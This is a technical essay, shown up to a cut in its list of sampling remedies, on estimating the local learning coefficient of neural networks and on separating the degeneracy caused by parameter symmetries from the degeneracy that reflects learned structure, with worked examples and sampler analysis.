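# Separating learned structure from trivial degeneracy in estimates of the local learning coefficient

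## What the learning coefficient measures and why its value is ambiguous

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. If a network has d weights, each setting of them is a point in d-dimensional space. Large networks have many more weights than they need to fit their examples, so d is a poor guide to how complicated a trained network is. One proposed replacement is the local learning coefficient, λ, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed with his students and collaborators. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's quantity to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it for large models.

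The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly the network does when its weights are w. With squared error, it is the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer. The population loss averages over everything the data source could produce, while the training loss, written Lₙ(w), averages over the n examples available. The learning coefficient λ is a property of the population loss, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic task, so estimates of λ have to use the training loss.

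In the simplest case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a minimum. A minimum is degenerate if there are directions in weight space along which the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically, as w⁴ does near zero. Neural networks have a lot of degeneracy. The learning coefficient λ measures how much there is around a given solution, and a lower λ means more degeneracy.

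### Volume scaling

Take a solution w₀ at a minimum of the population loss, draw a small ball around it, and allow a small excess loss t. Let V(t) be the volume of those weight settings in the ball whose loss is less than L(w₀) + t. As t goes to zero this volume shrinks, and λ is the exponent that says how fast:

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ

Halving the tolerance t divides the volume by 2^λ. The volume halves if λ is 1, falls to 1/32 of its size if λ is 5, and falls only to about 71% if λ is 1/2. Lau and colleagues equivalently describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved. The exact law also includes a power of log(1/t), set by a whole number m called the multiplicity. This factor grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/t, so λ still determines the rate at which the volume shrinks.

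Losses that are sums of squares show how λ gets its value. If the loss is w² for a single weight, the weights with loss at most t form an interval of length 2√t. With two weights and loss w₁² + w₂², they form a disc of area πt. With D squares, they form a D-dimensional ball of radius √t, whose volume is proportional to (√t)^D = t^(D/2), so λ = D/2. Making the parabolas steeper or shallower changes the constant c but not the exponent.

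When every weight contributes its own squared term to the loss, λ = d/2, where d is the number of weights. Statisticians call such a model regular, and linear regression is the standard example. Suppose instead that there are ten weights and the loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other two weights can take any value in the ball without affecting the loss. They multiply the volume by the same constant at every t, so they don't change the exponent, and λ is 4 rather than d/2 = 5.

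This exponent matters in Bayesian learning because it sets the complexity term in the free energy. For a sample of n examples, the free energy of the region around w₀ (the negative logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data) is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures complexity. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) derives the formula for regular models, where each weight adds ½ log n because the data confine it to a range of width about 1/√n. In singular models the complexity term is still λ log n, but it can be far smaller. A Bayesian learner therefore favors a solution with lower λ when n is small, even if it fits somewhat worse, and moves to the more accurate and more complex solution once n is large enough.

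### Two weights that act as one

The smallest network with this problem has two weights in a chain. Given an input x, it outputs y = abx, where a and b are the weights. The correct output is y = x. The error on an input x is therefore (ab − 1)x, so the population loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². We scale the inputs so that the loss equals (ab − 1)².

Any pair with ab = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, 1/2) or (10, 1/10), is a perfect solution, so the minima form a curve. Near (1, 1), with a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, we have ab − 1 = u + v + uv, so the loss is close to (u + v)² for small u and v. This single squared term measures movement across the curve, since moving along the curve leaves the loss at zero.

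The volume calculation also gives λ = 1/2 for the chain. For a given a, the loss is below t when b is within √t/a of 1/a. Integrating the widths of these intervals over a from 1/2 to 2 gives an area of about 2.77√t. Reducing t from 0.01 to 0.0025 halves this area, from 0.277 to 0.139. For a regular loss in two weights, u² + v², the same change reduces the area to a quarter, from 0.031 to 0.008, which corresponds to λ = d/2 = 1.

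Replacing a and b with the coordinates p = ab and r = a/b shows this more simply, and the method carries over to bigger networks. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. In the new coordinates the loss is (p − 1)², which doesn't depend on r, so the weight-like quantity p contributes 1/2 to λ and r contributes zero.

The curve ab = 1 exists because of a parameter symmetry, a transformation of the weights that doesn't change the network's function. Here the symmetry multiplies a by a positive number c and divides b by c. A point's orbit is the set of all settings the symmetry can reach from it. The orbit of (1, 1) is the one-dimensional branch of ab = 1 where both weights are positive.

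The initialisation, not the task, determines where a trained network ends up on this curve. In *PSA*, a forum post on such symmetries, Lucius Bushnaq points out that gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the squares of the two weights. A chain that starts at (2, 2) therefore ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (2, 1) ends near (1.82, 0.55). Both learn the same line, and λ is 1/2 at both endpoints.

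### The estimator

Researchers cannot measure volumes directly in a million dimensions. In practice, they randomly sample weight settings near the solution, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much higher their average loss is than the solution's.

A single weight w with loss w² shows why this gives λ. Suppose w is drawn with probability proportional to exp(−τw²), where τ is large, so that draws concentrate at low loss. The average of w² under this bell curve is 1/(2τ), and multiplying by τ gives 1/2, which is λ. If the loss is a sum of D squared weights, the result is D/2, and a weight that does not appear in the loss adds nothing. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) defines λ in a form that also covers degenerate losses. The integral of exp(−τ · excess loss) near the solution shrinks like τ^(−λ) times a power of log τ. The negative derivative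 of its logarithm with respect to τ is the average excess loss, so τ times that average tends to λ. The correction is −(m − 1)/log τ, which vanishes slowly when the multiplicity m is above 1.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses τ = nβ:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the sampled weights − Lₙ(w₀))

The samples come from a localised distribution, in which the probability of w is proportional to

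exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w₀|²)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is an inverse temperature that weakens the influence of the data so that the samples spread out. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because, in Watanabe's theory, the average sampled loss at that value matches the leading terms of the free energy. For n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086. The chain with λ = 1/2 should then have an average excess loss of about 0.00046, so the estimator has to detect quite small differences.

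The last setting, γ, is the localisation strength. It pulls samples back towards w₀. Without this pull, the distribution in the chain example would spread along the curve ab = 1 without limit and have infinite total mass. The pull also makes λ̂ depend on γ, although λ does not.

In practice the samples come from SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step moves the weights downhill on a small batch of examples, pulls them towards w₀, and adds random noise scaled to the step size. The resulting estimate λ̂ can differ from λ because n is finite, because of the strength γ of the pull towards w₀, or because the sampler has not explored properly.

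Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are products of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. A theorem gives the true λ for these networks, and the estimator was accurate at sizes up to 100 million parameters. Daniel Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician and coauthor of that work, discussed the limits of this test in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. Murfet said that deep linear networks are special and less degenerate than ordinary ones. Murfet thought the absolute values for language models were most likely wrong, and trusted changes in the estimate more.

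A more basic objection is that λ̂ can treat a direction as flat when λ does not. λ describes the limit as t goes to zero, where a direction counts as flat only if it is exactly flat. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that any slight mismatch between what the network can represent and what the data require destroys exact degeneracy, except for the part that the architecture guarantees. For example, the loss w₁² + 0.00000001 · w₂² has λ = 1 because it is quadratic in both weights. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1, though, the estimator returns almost exactly 1/2, because the second weight's effect on the loss is too small to register at that sample size.

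The essay's example is networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), where the measured counterpart of λ is, to first order, a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons. This integral need not be a rational number, but λ always is. If the objection is right, much of the flatness that comes from what a network has learned is approximate, and it appears in λ̂ at realistic sample sizes but not in λ itself. The symmetries are exact and appear in both.

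### One value, several sources

The natural comparison for the learning coefficient λ is its regular value, d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The shortfall, d/2 − λ, is the total degeneracy that has to be divided among its sources. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats 2λ as the local effective dimension of a solution. On that reading, the shortfall is half the number of missing dimensions. But dimensions can be missing for unrelated reasons, as three models with two weights each show. The second model includes a ReLU, a hidden unit that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero.

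| Model | Correct answer | Solution | Loss, up to a constant | λ | Shortfall | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx | y = x | a = b = 1 | (ab − 1)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | rescaling symmetry |
| y = ax + b·ReLU(x − 5), inputs between −1 and 1 | y = x | a = 1, any b | (a − 1)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | a unit that never fires |
| y = abx | y = 0 | a = b = 0 | a²b² | 1/2 | 1/2 | two lines of solutions crossing |

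The first row is the chain from before. In the second, the hidden unit is active only for inputs above 5, which never occur, so its output is always zero and b can take any value. A unit whose output is zero on every input from the data distribution is called a dead unit.

The third row has the same architecture as the first but a different target. The rescaling symmetry is still there, but it leaves the solution (0, 0) fixed, since multiplying or dividing zero by c gives zero. The degeneracy instead arises because the network is correct whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. From there one can change a or b freely, but not both together. Levine shows that the volume for this loss scales as √t · log(1/t), so the exponent is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. The multiplicity separates this case from the other two, but the estimator returns one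 number, and the difference enters it only as a small correction at finite n.

The first two rows are examples of trivial degeneracy, which is present whatever the network has learned. The third is an example of structural degeneracy, which depends on the solution found and reflects how the network computes its answer. When people estimate λ, they hope to learn about structural degeneracy.

Murfet made much the same distinction in the AXRP interview. Nonlinearities produce "boring generic symmetries", such as ReLU rescaling. These are enough to prove from a network's architecture alone that it is singular, but Murfet thought there would be little reason to care about the theory if they were the only degeneracy. Murfet is interested in the degeneracy that differs in kind between regions of weight space because the solutions there model the data in qualitatively different ways. Murfet also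 doubted that "symmetry" is the right word for this second type, and the crossing lines are a fair illustration of why.

Dmitry Vaintrob was harsher in the discussion under *PSA*, calling the generic symmetries "boring, spurious things" and complaining that early work in singular learning theory had made such a big deal of them. Defenders of the theory mostly agree that these symmetries are uninteresting but dispute the complaint. In the exchange on *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* (RLCT, or real log canonical threshold, is the learning coefficient), one defender granted that generic symmetries affect λ, called them the uninteresting ones, and said it was a common misconception that the theory amounts to them. Bushnaq replied that there are also symmetries that are neither generic nor artefacts of finite data, and that their number varies from region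 to region with the network's internal structure.

There is fairly wide agreement that two kinds of degeneracy exist, but less on where to draw the line between them. Dead units are hard to classify. Another commenter under *PSA* lists them, along with units that always fire and so behave linearly, among the non-generic symmetries, since a unit is dead only at some solutions and on some data. Murfet's test is whether the degeneracy depends on the solution, and by that test a dead unit's degeneracy is interesting. But we learn nothing from its free weights about how the remaining units compute the answer, which is the reason to count it as trivial. A unit that always fires is harder to classify, because the network may well be using it.

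### Where symmetries do their damage

Symmetries do not contaminate λ, so a better method would not need to remove them from it. An exactly flat direction adds zero to λ, so in the coordinates p and r, the loss (p − 1)² has λ = 1/2 whether or not r exists. A one-weight network y = px, trained on the same line, has the same loss and the same λ. A chain of ten weights multiplied together also has λ = 1/2.

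The shortfall does change, from 0 for the one-weight network to 1/2 for the chain of two and 4.5 for the chain of ten, although all three have learned the same function, y = x. Using the shortfall, or the ratio of λ to d, to measure how simple a solution the network had found would rank the longest chain as by far the simplest. The error comes entirely from d, since a symmetry leaves λ correct but makes comparing it with the parameter count misleading.

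Only continuous symmetries do this. The chain also has a discrete symmetry, which flips the signs of both weights, and wider networks have many more, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Varadarajan and colleagues note that a finite group of symmetries takes a weight setting to finitely many others. Such a group therefore creates no flat directions, leaves λ unchanged, and requires no correction to the parameter count.

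For continuous symmetries, the natural correction is to compare λ with half the number of weights left after subtracting the dimension of the orbit. At (1, 1) in the two-weight chain, this is (2 − 1)/2, which equals λ, so the symmetry accounts for the whole shortfall. At the origin of the third model, the orbit has dimension zero, so the corrected value stays at 1 and the shortfall of 1/2 correctly remains. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that symmetry can account for the whole shortfall even at points where the set of functions a network can express is singular and one would expect λ to drop. For networks with polynomial nonlinearities, and under a condition on all the weight settings that produce the function, λ at these points equals half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry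 group.

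## Counting and subtracting known symmetries

The two-weight chain needed a single subtraction because it has one continuous symmetry, whose orbit is a curve. A larger network has many symmetries, and the number of flat directions they create can differ from one solution to the next. The general procedure has four steps:

1. List the continuous symmetries of the architecture and of the loss.
2. Find g, the dimension of the orbit at the trained weights.
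3. Subtract g from the number of weights d, which leaves D = d − g.
4. Compare λ with D/2. Any gap is degeneracy that the listed symmetries don't explain.

This is called the quotient method because a quotient is the space in which each orbit counts as a single point. It works because directions along which the loss is constant do not change λ, as seen in the chain. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) proves a general form of this result that also covers redundancies that look less like symmetries. For example, replacing one weight w with a sum u₁ + u₂ adds one flat direction, which step 3 subtracts.

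### Making the list

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries component by component. The number of flat directions follows from the size of each symmetry group.

| Component | Change with no effect on the result | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden layer of h identical units | reorder the units | 0 |
| Layer of tanh units | flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
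| Layer of h ReLU units | multiply a unit's incoming weights by c > 0, divide its outgoing weights by c | h |
| Two linear layers joined by h units | change the basis between them | up to h² |
| Batch normalisation after m units | rescale each unit's incoming weights | m |
| Softmax output fed by n features | add the same vector to every row of the weight matrix | n |
| Attention head, query and key matrices of width k | change the basis between them | up to k² |
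| Attention head, value and output matrices of width v | change the basis between them | up to v² |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal to a standard mean and spread, which undoes any earlier rescaling. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, which stay the same if a constant is added to every score. A network has the symmetries of its parts, so the list of symmetries for a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) comes mostly from going through its components.

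The first two rows of the table add nothing to the count because reorderings and sign flips are finite symmetries, but rescaling is continuous. The forum post *Swap and Scale* allows any non-zero scaling factor, but it must be positive for a ReLU. For example, a ReLU with input 2 outputs 2. If its incoming weights change sign, its input becomes −2 and it outputs 0, and no change to the outgoing weights can recover the signal.

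Rescaling a unit by a factor c slightly above 1 moves its weights along the flat direction. Its incoming weights and bias grow in proportion to their size, and its outgoing weights shrink in proportion to theirs. Each hidden unit has its own factor, so there is one flat direction per hidden unit. For shallow networks, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, away from degenerate weight settings, these are the only directions along the orbit, and every other small change to the weights changes the function.

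A ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has six incoming weights, three outgoing weights and four biases, so d = 13. Subtracting the three rescaling symmetries, one per hidden unit, leaves D = 10, so λ should be compared with D/2 = 5 rather than d/2 = 6.5.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved a result for every ReLU network with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer. The number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, and some region of weight space reaches that maximum. In the example, a perfect solution in that region has λ = 5, provided the data cover enough of the input space to expose every bend in the function.

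The list has to include symmetries of the loss as well as those of the function, because λ depends on the weights only through the loss. The softmax row is a mild case, where the scores change but the probabilities don't. Zhao and colleagues give a stronger example from self-supervised learning, in which a linear network has m outputs and the loss depends only on the dot products between outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the dot products. This adds m(m − 1)/2 flat directions, or 45 for ten outputs, that a list of function symmetries alone would omit.

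### When symmetry explains the whole shortfall

The conditions under which D/2 equals λ exactly are clearest for polynomial networks, whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power and have no biases. Graziani (2026) set out the terminology in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*.

The rank at a weight setting is the number of independent ways the network's function changes, to first order, under small changes to the weights. Small changes along the orbit leave the function the same. The symmetry group here consists of reorderings of the hidden units and one rescaling per hidden unit, so the rank is at most d minus the number of hidden units.

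Graziani calls a weight setting "full" if each weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, every hidden unit has some non-zero incoming and some non-zero outgoing weight, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. The symmetry acts freely at such a setting, so the orbit has its maximum dimension and D is the same at every full setting. A full setting is "good" if its rank reaches D, which means that the only small weight changes that leave the function unchanged to first order are those along the orbit.

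The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that produce it. Graziani proved in November 2026 that if only full settings produce the function, and every real setting in its fibre is good, then λ = D/2 with multiplicity 1. Near a good setting, we can choose coordinates so that the function depends on exactly D of them, and on each independently. The loss is then equivalent to a sum of D squares, which gives λ = D/2.

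The condition covers the whole fibre because Graziani's λ is defined for a region of weight space, and the most degenerate solution in that region determines its value. For the local coefficient at one trained network, the proof needs only that network's weights to be good, and in practice one rank computation at those weights is enough to check this.

Graziani's main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring units each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and 4 rescalings, so D = 8. The example function maps inputs x and y to the pair (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². All the weight settings that produce this function are good, so λ = 4, even though the function is a singular point of the set of functions the network can express.

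If the rank R is smaller than D at a full setting, the theorem gives way to a bound:

λ ≤ (D + R)/4

R directions have a quadratic term and contribute 1/2 each. The loss has no quadratic term in the remaining D − R directions. Its first nonzero term there cannot be cubic, because the loss would then fall below its minimum on one side, so it rises at most as fast as a fourth power. A loss of w⁴ is below t only for w in a range proportional to t^(1/4), so each of these directions contributes at most 1/4. If the rank in the 12-weight network fell to 7, λ would be at most 3.75, compared with 4 when the symmetry accounts for all the degeneracy.

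A single squaring unit, y = b·a²·x², shows a drop of this kind at a weight setting that isn't full. Multiplying a by c and dividing b by c² leaves the output unchanged, so D = 1, and λ is 1/2 for any non-zero target. If the target is y = 0, the loss is proportional to a⁴b², and λ falls to 1/4 because a enters through its fourth power.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, proved that if the power is high enough, the rank drops exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another. But for three weight matrices and layers up to ten units wide, their condition requires a power above 72,900. Graziani covers a more usable case. Every full setting is good when the network has a single hidden layer, no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, and the power is at least 3. For architectures outside these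 cases, the rank has to be computed.

### An attention head, worked through

The orbit can also be smaller than the symmetry group, as in an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. Each position has a vector of E numbers, which the head multiplies by a matrix A to get a query and by a matrix B to get a key. Both matrices have E rows and k columns. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights.

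The scores depend on A and B only through the product C = ABᵀ. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M, replacing A with AM and B with B(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves C unchanged. This is the chain's rescaling with the matrix M in place of the number c.

Varadarajan and colleagues calculated λ exactly for such a head. The head sits on top of a fixed encoder and learns to reproduce the attention weights of a teacher head, and only the weights in A and B vary. It is part of a graph transformer, which takes networks of connected nodes as input, but the counting would be the same for text input. Let the embedding width E be 8 and the head width k be 4, so that A and B have 32 weights each and d = 64.

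In the first case, the teacher's product C has rank 4, the maximum for a head of this width. The columns of A are then linearly independent, as are those of B, so every change of basis moves the weights. The orbit has dimension 4² = 16, which gives D = 48 and λ = 24, and symmetry explains the whole shortfall of 8.

If the teacher's C has rank 2, the student needs only two of its four columns. The result then applies to the solution in which the other two columns of A and B are zero. Here λ = 19.5, so the shortfall is 32 − 19.5 = 12.5.

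The orbit dimension follows from a change of basis close to the identity, M = I + εX, where X is any 4-by-4 matrix and ε is tiny. This moves A by εAX and B by −εBXᵀ. The last two columns of A and B are zero, so AX depends only on the first two rows of X, and BXᵀ depends only on the first two columns of X. All entries of X except the four in the bottom-right corner therefore move A or B, so the orbit has dimension 12 and accounts for 6 of the 12.5.

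That leaves D = 52, and 26 − 19.5 = 6.5 still to explain. The 52 directions fall into two groups:

- In 28 of them, C changes to first order. Each has its own squared term, and together they contribute 14 to λ.
- The other 24 are entries in the unused columns, 12 in A and 12 in B. They affect C only through a product VS, where V is a 6-by-2 matrix and S is 2-by-6, and the target for that product is zero.

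The second group is a matrix version of the model with loss a²b², whose solutions cross at the origin. If each of the 24 entries had its own squared term in the loss, they would add 12 to λ. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe's 2005 formula gives 5.5 instead, a difference of 6.5.

The 5.5 comes from counting the dimensions of the largest set of zero-loss settings in this block. The product VS is zero if V uses only one direction of the two-dimensional space between the matrices and S uses only the perpendicular one. Describing these settings takes six numbers for V, six for S and one angle, so the set has 13 dimensions. The remaining 11 of the block's 24 dimensions contribute 1/2 each.

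The same formulas cover every teacher rank for this head:

| Teacher rank | λ | Shortfall | Explained by the orbit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 17 | 15 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The last column falls steadily as the teacher uses more of the head. At ranks 1 and 3 the multiplicity is 2, so with nβ at about 1,086, an estimate would be about 0.14 below λ even with perfect sampling.

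Subtracting the dimension of the symmetry group, k² = 16, at every rank overstates the degeneracy due to symmetry when the head has unused columns. At teacher rank 2, this subtraction gives (64 − 16)/2 = 24 and a leftover of 4.5, and so attributes to symmetry two units of degeneracy that come from the unused columns. The 4.5 measures how far λ lies below its value for a head that uses its full rank, not the degeneracy that remains once symmetry is accounted for. Graziani could subtract the whole group because the symmetry acts freely at full settings, but a head with two empty columns is not full.

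The correction is a smaller share of the total in realistic heads. A full-rank head has 2Ek weights and an orbit of dimension k², so the orbit's share is k/(2E). This is 25% here, but about 4% at the sizes used in GPT-2 small (an OpenAI language model from 2019), where E = 768 and k = 64.

### What the calculation assumes

Varadarajan and colleagues assume that every change to C changes the attention weights on the data by a corresponding amount, a condition they call score identifiability. It fails if the encoder's vectors have no component along some direction, because changes to C along that direction then have no effect. It also fails if some change to C only adds a constant to all the scores within each row, which the softmax ignores. They stress that the condition has to be checked for the actual encoder and data, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it. If it fails, their formula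 need not hold, and degeneracy that comes from the data can end up in the leftover.

The result for ranks below 4 also applies only to solutions in the orbit of the pair of matrices whose unused columns are zero. Other pairs with the same product C have nonzero unused columns that cancel out, and Varadarajan and colleagues did not calculate λ for these pairs.

In one of these pairs, all four columns of A are independent and the unused columns of B are zero. V is then a fixed matrix with independent columns rather than a small perturbation, so VS is zero only if S is zero. Each of the 12 entries of S gets its own squared term, so the block contributes 6 instead of 5.5, and λ = 20. Because the columns of A are independent, the orbit has dimension 16, and the leftover is 24 − 20 = 4.

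Both heads compute the same thing, but one has a leftover of 6.5 and the other a leftover of 4. Only 0.5 of that gap is a difference in λ, and the other 2 comes from the size of the orbit. A comparison of two heads should therefore include λ as well as the leftovers. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, favours the solution with empty columns because it has the smallest sum of squared weights for a given C. Without weight decay, there is less reason to expect that solution.

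Varadarajan and colleagues did not run a sampler, but they suggest testing SGLD and two other sampling methods against their exact values. This would be a good check because those values include degeneracy from both sources.

### Bounds from the Hessian

Most trained networks have no formula for λ, but the Hessian can still give a range. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank H is the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. At a perfect solution under squared error this is the same number as the rank R above. The reasoning behind Graziani's bound applies to any number of weights:

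H/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + H)/4

The lower bound holds because higher-order terms cannot cancel a quadratic rise close to the minimum. The upper bound, which Graziani takes from earlier work by Shaowei Lin, holds because each of the d − H directions without a quadratic term contributes at most 1/4.

For the head with a rank-2 teacher, H = 28 and d = 64, so λ lies between 14 and 23. The 12 orbit directions are exactly flat and contribute nothing to λ, but the upper bound includes 1/4 for each. Removing them leaves 52 weights and narrows the range to 14 to 20. The true value, 19.5, is near the top of this range. Subtracting 16 instead of 12 would give an upper bound of 19, which is below the true value.

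At teacher rank 4, the range is 24 to 28 before the correction and exactly 24 after it. At rank 3, the corrected upper bound is 22, which equals λ.

The lower bound of 14, half the rank of the Hessian, would be a poor estimate of λ on its own. Kohn and colleagues note that λ equals half the rank if the quadratic approximation of the loss is exact, but here it isn't. The Hessian has 36 zero eigenvalues, one for each direction in which the loss has no quadratic rise, and only 12 of them come from the symmetry. Treating all 36 directions as exactly flat would overstate the degeneracy by 5.5.

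The Hessians of real networks tend to have many tiny eigenvalues rather than exact zeros, so the rank depends on the cutoff below which an eigenvalue is treated as zero.

### What a leftover does not reveal

A leftover of 6.5 means the head's solution is simpler than the architecture allows, but it isn't enough to determine what the head computes. Two teachers of rank 2 can attend to completely different things, and as long as the assumptions hold, both students have λ = 19.5 and a leftover of 6.5.

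Graziani's 12-weight network is a stronger example because it can compute the same function, (x² − y²)², by two different mechanisms. The first squares x and y, forms x² + y² and x² − y², and squares those. The second squares x + y and x − y, forms x² + y² and 2xy, squares those, and subtracts the second square from the first. No rescaling or reordering turns one mechanism into the other. Both have λ = 4 and a leftover of zero, so an interpretability researcher could not use either number to determine which mechanism the network had learned.

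The method also needs a complete list of symmetries, because any missing symmetry stays in the remainder and looks like learned structure. For some architectures the list is provably complete. According to Zhao and colleagues, reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks under known conditions. Both are discrete, so they create no flat directions to subtract. For attention layers without the softmax, three symmetries have been proven to be the only ones. With the softmax, completeness is only a conjecture, supported by numerical evidence.

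Subtracting known symmetries works worst for ReLU networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) tests how often rescaling is the only continuous symmetry, sampling 5,000 weight settings for each architecture. At widths of 5, 10 and 15, the share of networks that reached the maximum rank was 25%, 48% and 66% at depth 4, and 1%, 3% and 5% at depth 6. Subtracting only the rescalings would therefore leave some degeneracy in almost every depth-6 network, and this would not be learned structure, because the networks were never trained on a task.

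This doesn't contradict Grillo and Montúfar, whose theorem guarantees that some region reaches the maximum, not that a typical network does. They also show that pruning isn't a complete remedy, because inactive units are only one source of extra flat directions. They construct a region of ReLU networks with extra flat directions in which no unit can be removed without changing the function.

Finally, the leftover is a difference between two larger numbers, so it magnifies errors in λ. The values for the attention head come from a theorem, but for an ordinary network only the estimate λ̂ is available. If λ̂ for the rank-2 head were 10% too high, at 21.45, the leftover would shrink from 6.5 to 4.55, an error of 30%. Murfet advises trusting changes in λ̂ more than its absolute value, but the subtraction needs the absolute value.

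## How the sampler responds to flat and nearly flat directions

λ is the same at every point of an orbit, but λ̂, which the subtraction has to use for most networks, can vary along it. The sampler takes steps of a certain length and feels a pull that grows with distance from w₀, and a symmetry changes lengths and distances in weight space even though it leaves the function alone.

### What one direction contributes

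Suppose the loss rises from the solution as ½hx², where x is the distance moved in some direction and h is the curvature. The localised distribution then gives x a probability proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²). This is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average excess loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

A steep direction contributes almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate and a flat one contributes zero, which agrees with λ. Directions of intermediate steepness contribute a value between 0 and 1/2, which does not match their contribution to λ. For example, a direction with h = γ/(nβ) contributes 1/4, and much shallower ones contribute almost nothing.

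For the two-weight chain, the loss near a solution (a, b) is approximately (bu + av)², where u and v are small changes to a and b. The curvature is zero along the orbit and 2(a² + b²) across it. With nβ = γ = 100:

- At (1, 1), h = 4, so the contribution is ½ · 400/500 = 0.40.
- At (10, 0.1), h = 200.02, so the contribution is ½ · 20,002/20,102, or about 0.50.

λ is 1/2 at both points. The discrepancy comes entirely from the direction across the orbit, whose steepness depends on where along the orbit training stopped. For a network of 1,000 independent chains, λ̂ would be about 400 in one case and 498 in the other.

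Weakening the pull to γ = 1, with nβ = 1,086, brings both estimates within 0.0002 of 1/2. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, and warn that a large γ can outweigh the loss. They still used γ = 100 for a network with 1.9 million weights trained to recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 examples and the usual β, any direction in that network with curvature below about 0.018 contributes less than half of its full value. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localised estimate converges to λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved this or worked out the conditions.

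### Step size and drift

The formula assumes perfect sampling, but SGLD moves in steps of finite size ε. Write P for nβh + γ. If we ignore the noise from using small batches, each step multiplies x by (1 − εP/2) and adds random noise of variance ε. The variance settles at 1/(P(1 − εP/4)), which is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εP/4). If εP reaches 4, it never settles. For the chain with nβ = γ = 100, this gives:

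| Step size ε | λ̂ at (1, 1) | λ̂ at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| close to zero | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.0002 | 0.41 | diverges |

A step size that works well at one point can therefore double the estimate at an equivalent point, or make it blow up. Lau and colleagues call step size the most important setting. To check it, they borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that accepts or rejects each step to cancel numerical error. They compute the acceptance probability without rejecting anything and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value means that the step size is too big and should come down. (Their paper prints this advice the wrong way round, but its own explanation of the test implies the correct version.)

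Steps that are too small make λ̂ too low instead. The spread in a direction takes about 1/(εP) steps to settle, so shallow directions settle last. If the sampled loss is still rising when the run ends, some of them have not finished spreading. This is why Lau and colleagues require the loss trace to be completely flat and discard the samples from before it levels off.

The sampler also drifts along the orbit. Only the pull opposes this drift, so the typical distance is 1/√γ, which is about 0.1 for γ = 100 and about 1 for γ = 1. Starting from (1, 1) with γ = 1, the sampler often reaches (2, 0.5), where the curvature across the orbit is 8.5 instead of 4. A weak pull therefore reduces the bias in the curvature formula but lets the sampler reach places with higher curvature, where its step size may be too large.

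### Four remedies

**Standard representatives.** We can move every network to an agreed point on its orbit before sampling. The natural choice is the point with the smallest sum of squared weights, where the weights are balanced. For a ReLU network:

1. For each hidden unit, find the length of its incoming weight vector (including the bias) and of its outgoing weight vector.
2. Multiply the incoming weights by c and divide the outgoing weights by c, where c is the square root of the outgoing length divided by the incoming length.
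3. In a deep network, repeat this until the lengths stop changing, because rescaling one layer changes the lengths in the next.
4. Check that the outputs have not changed, then sample from the new point.

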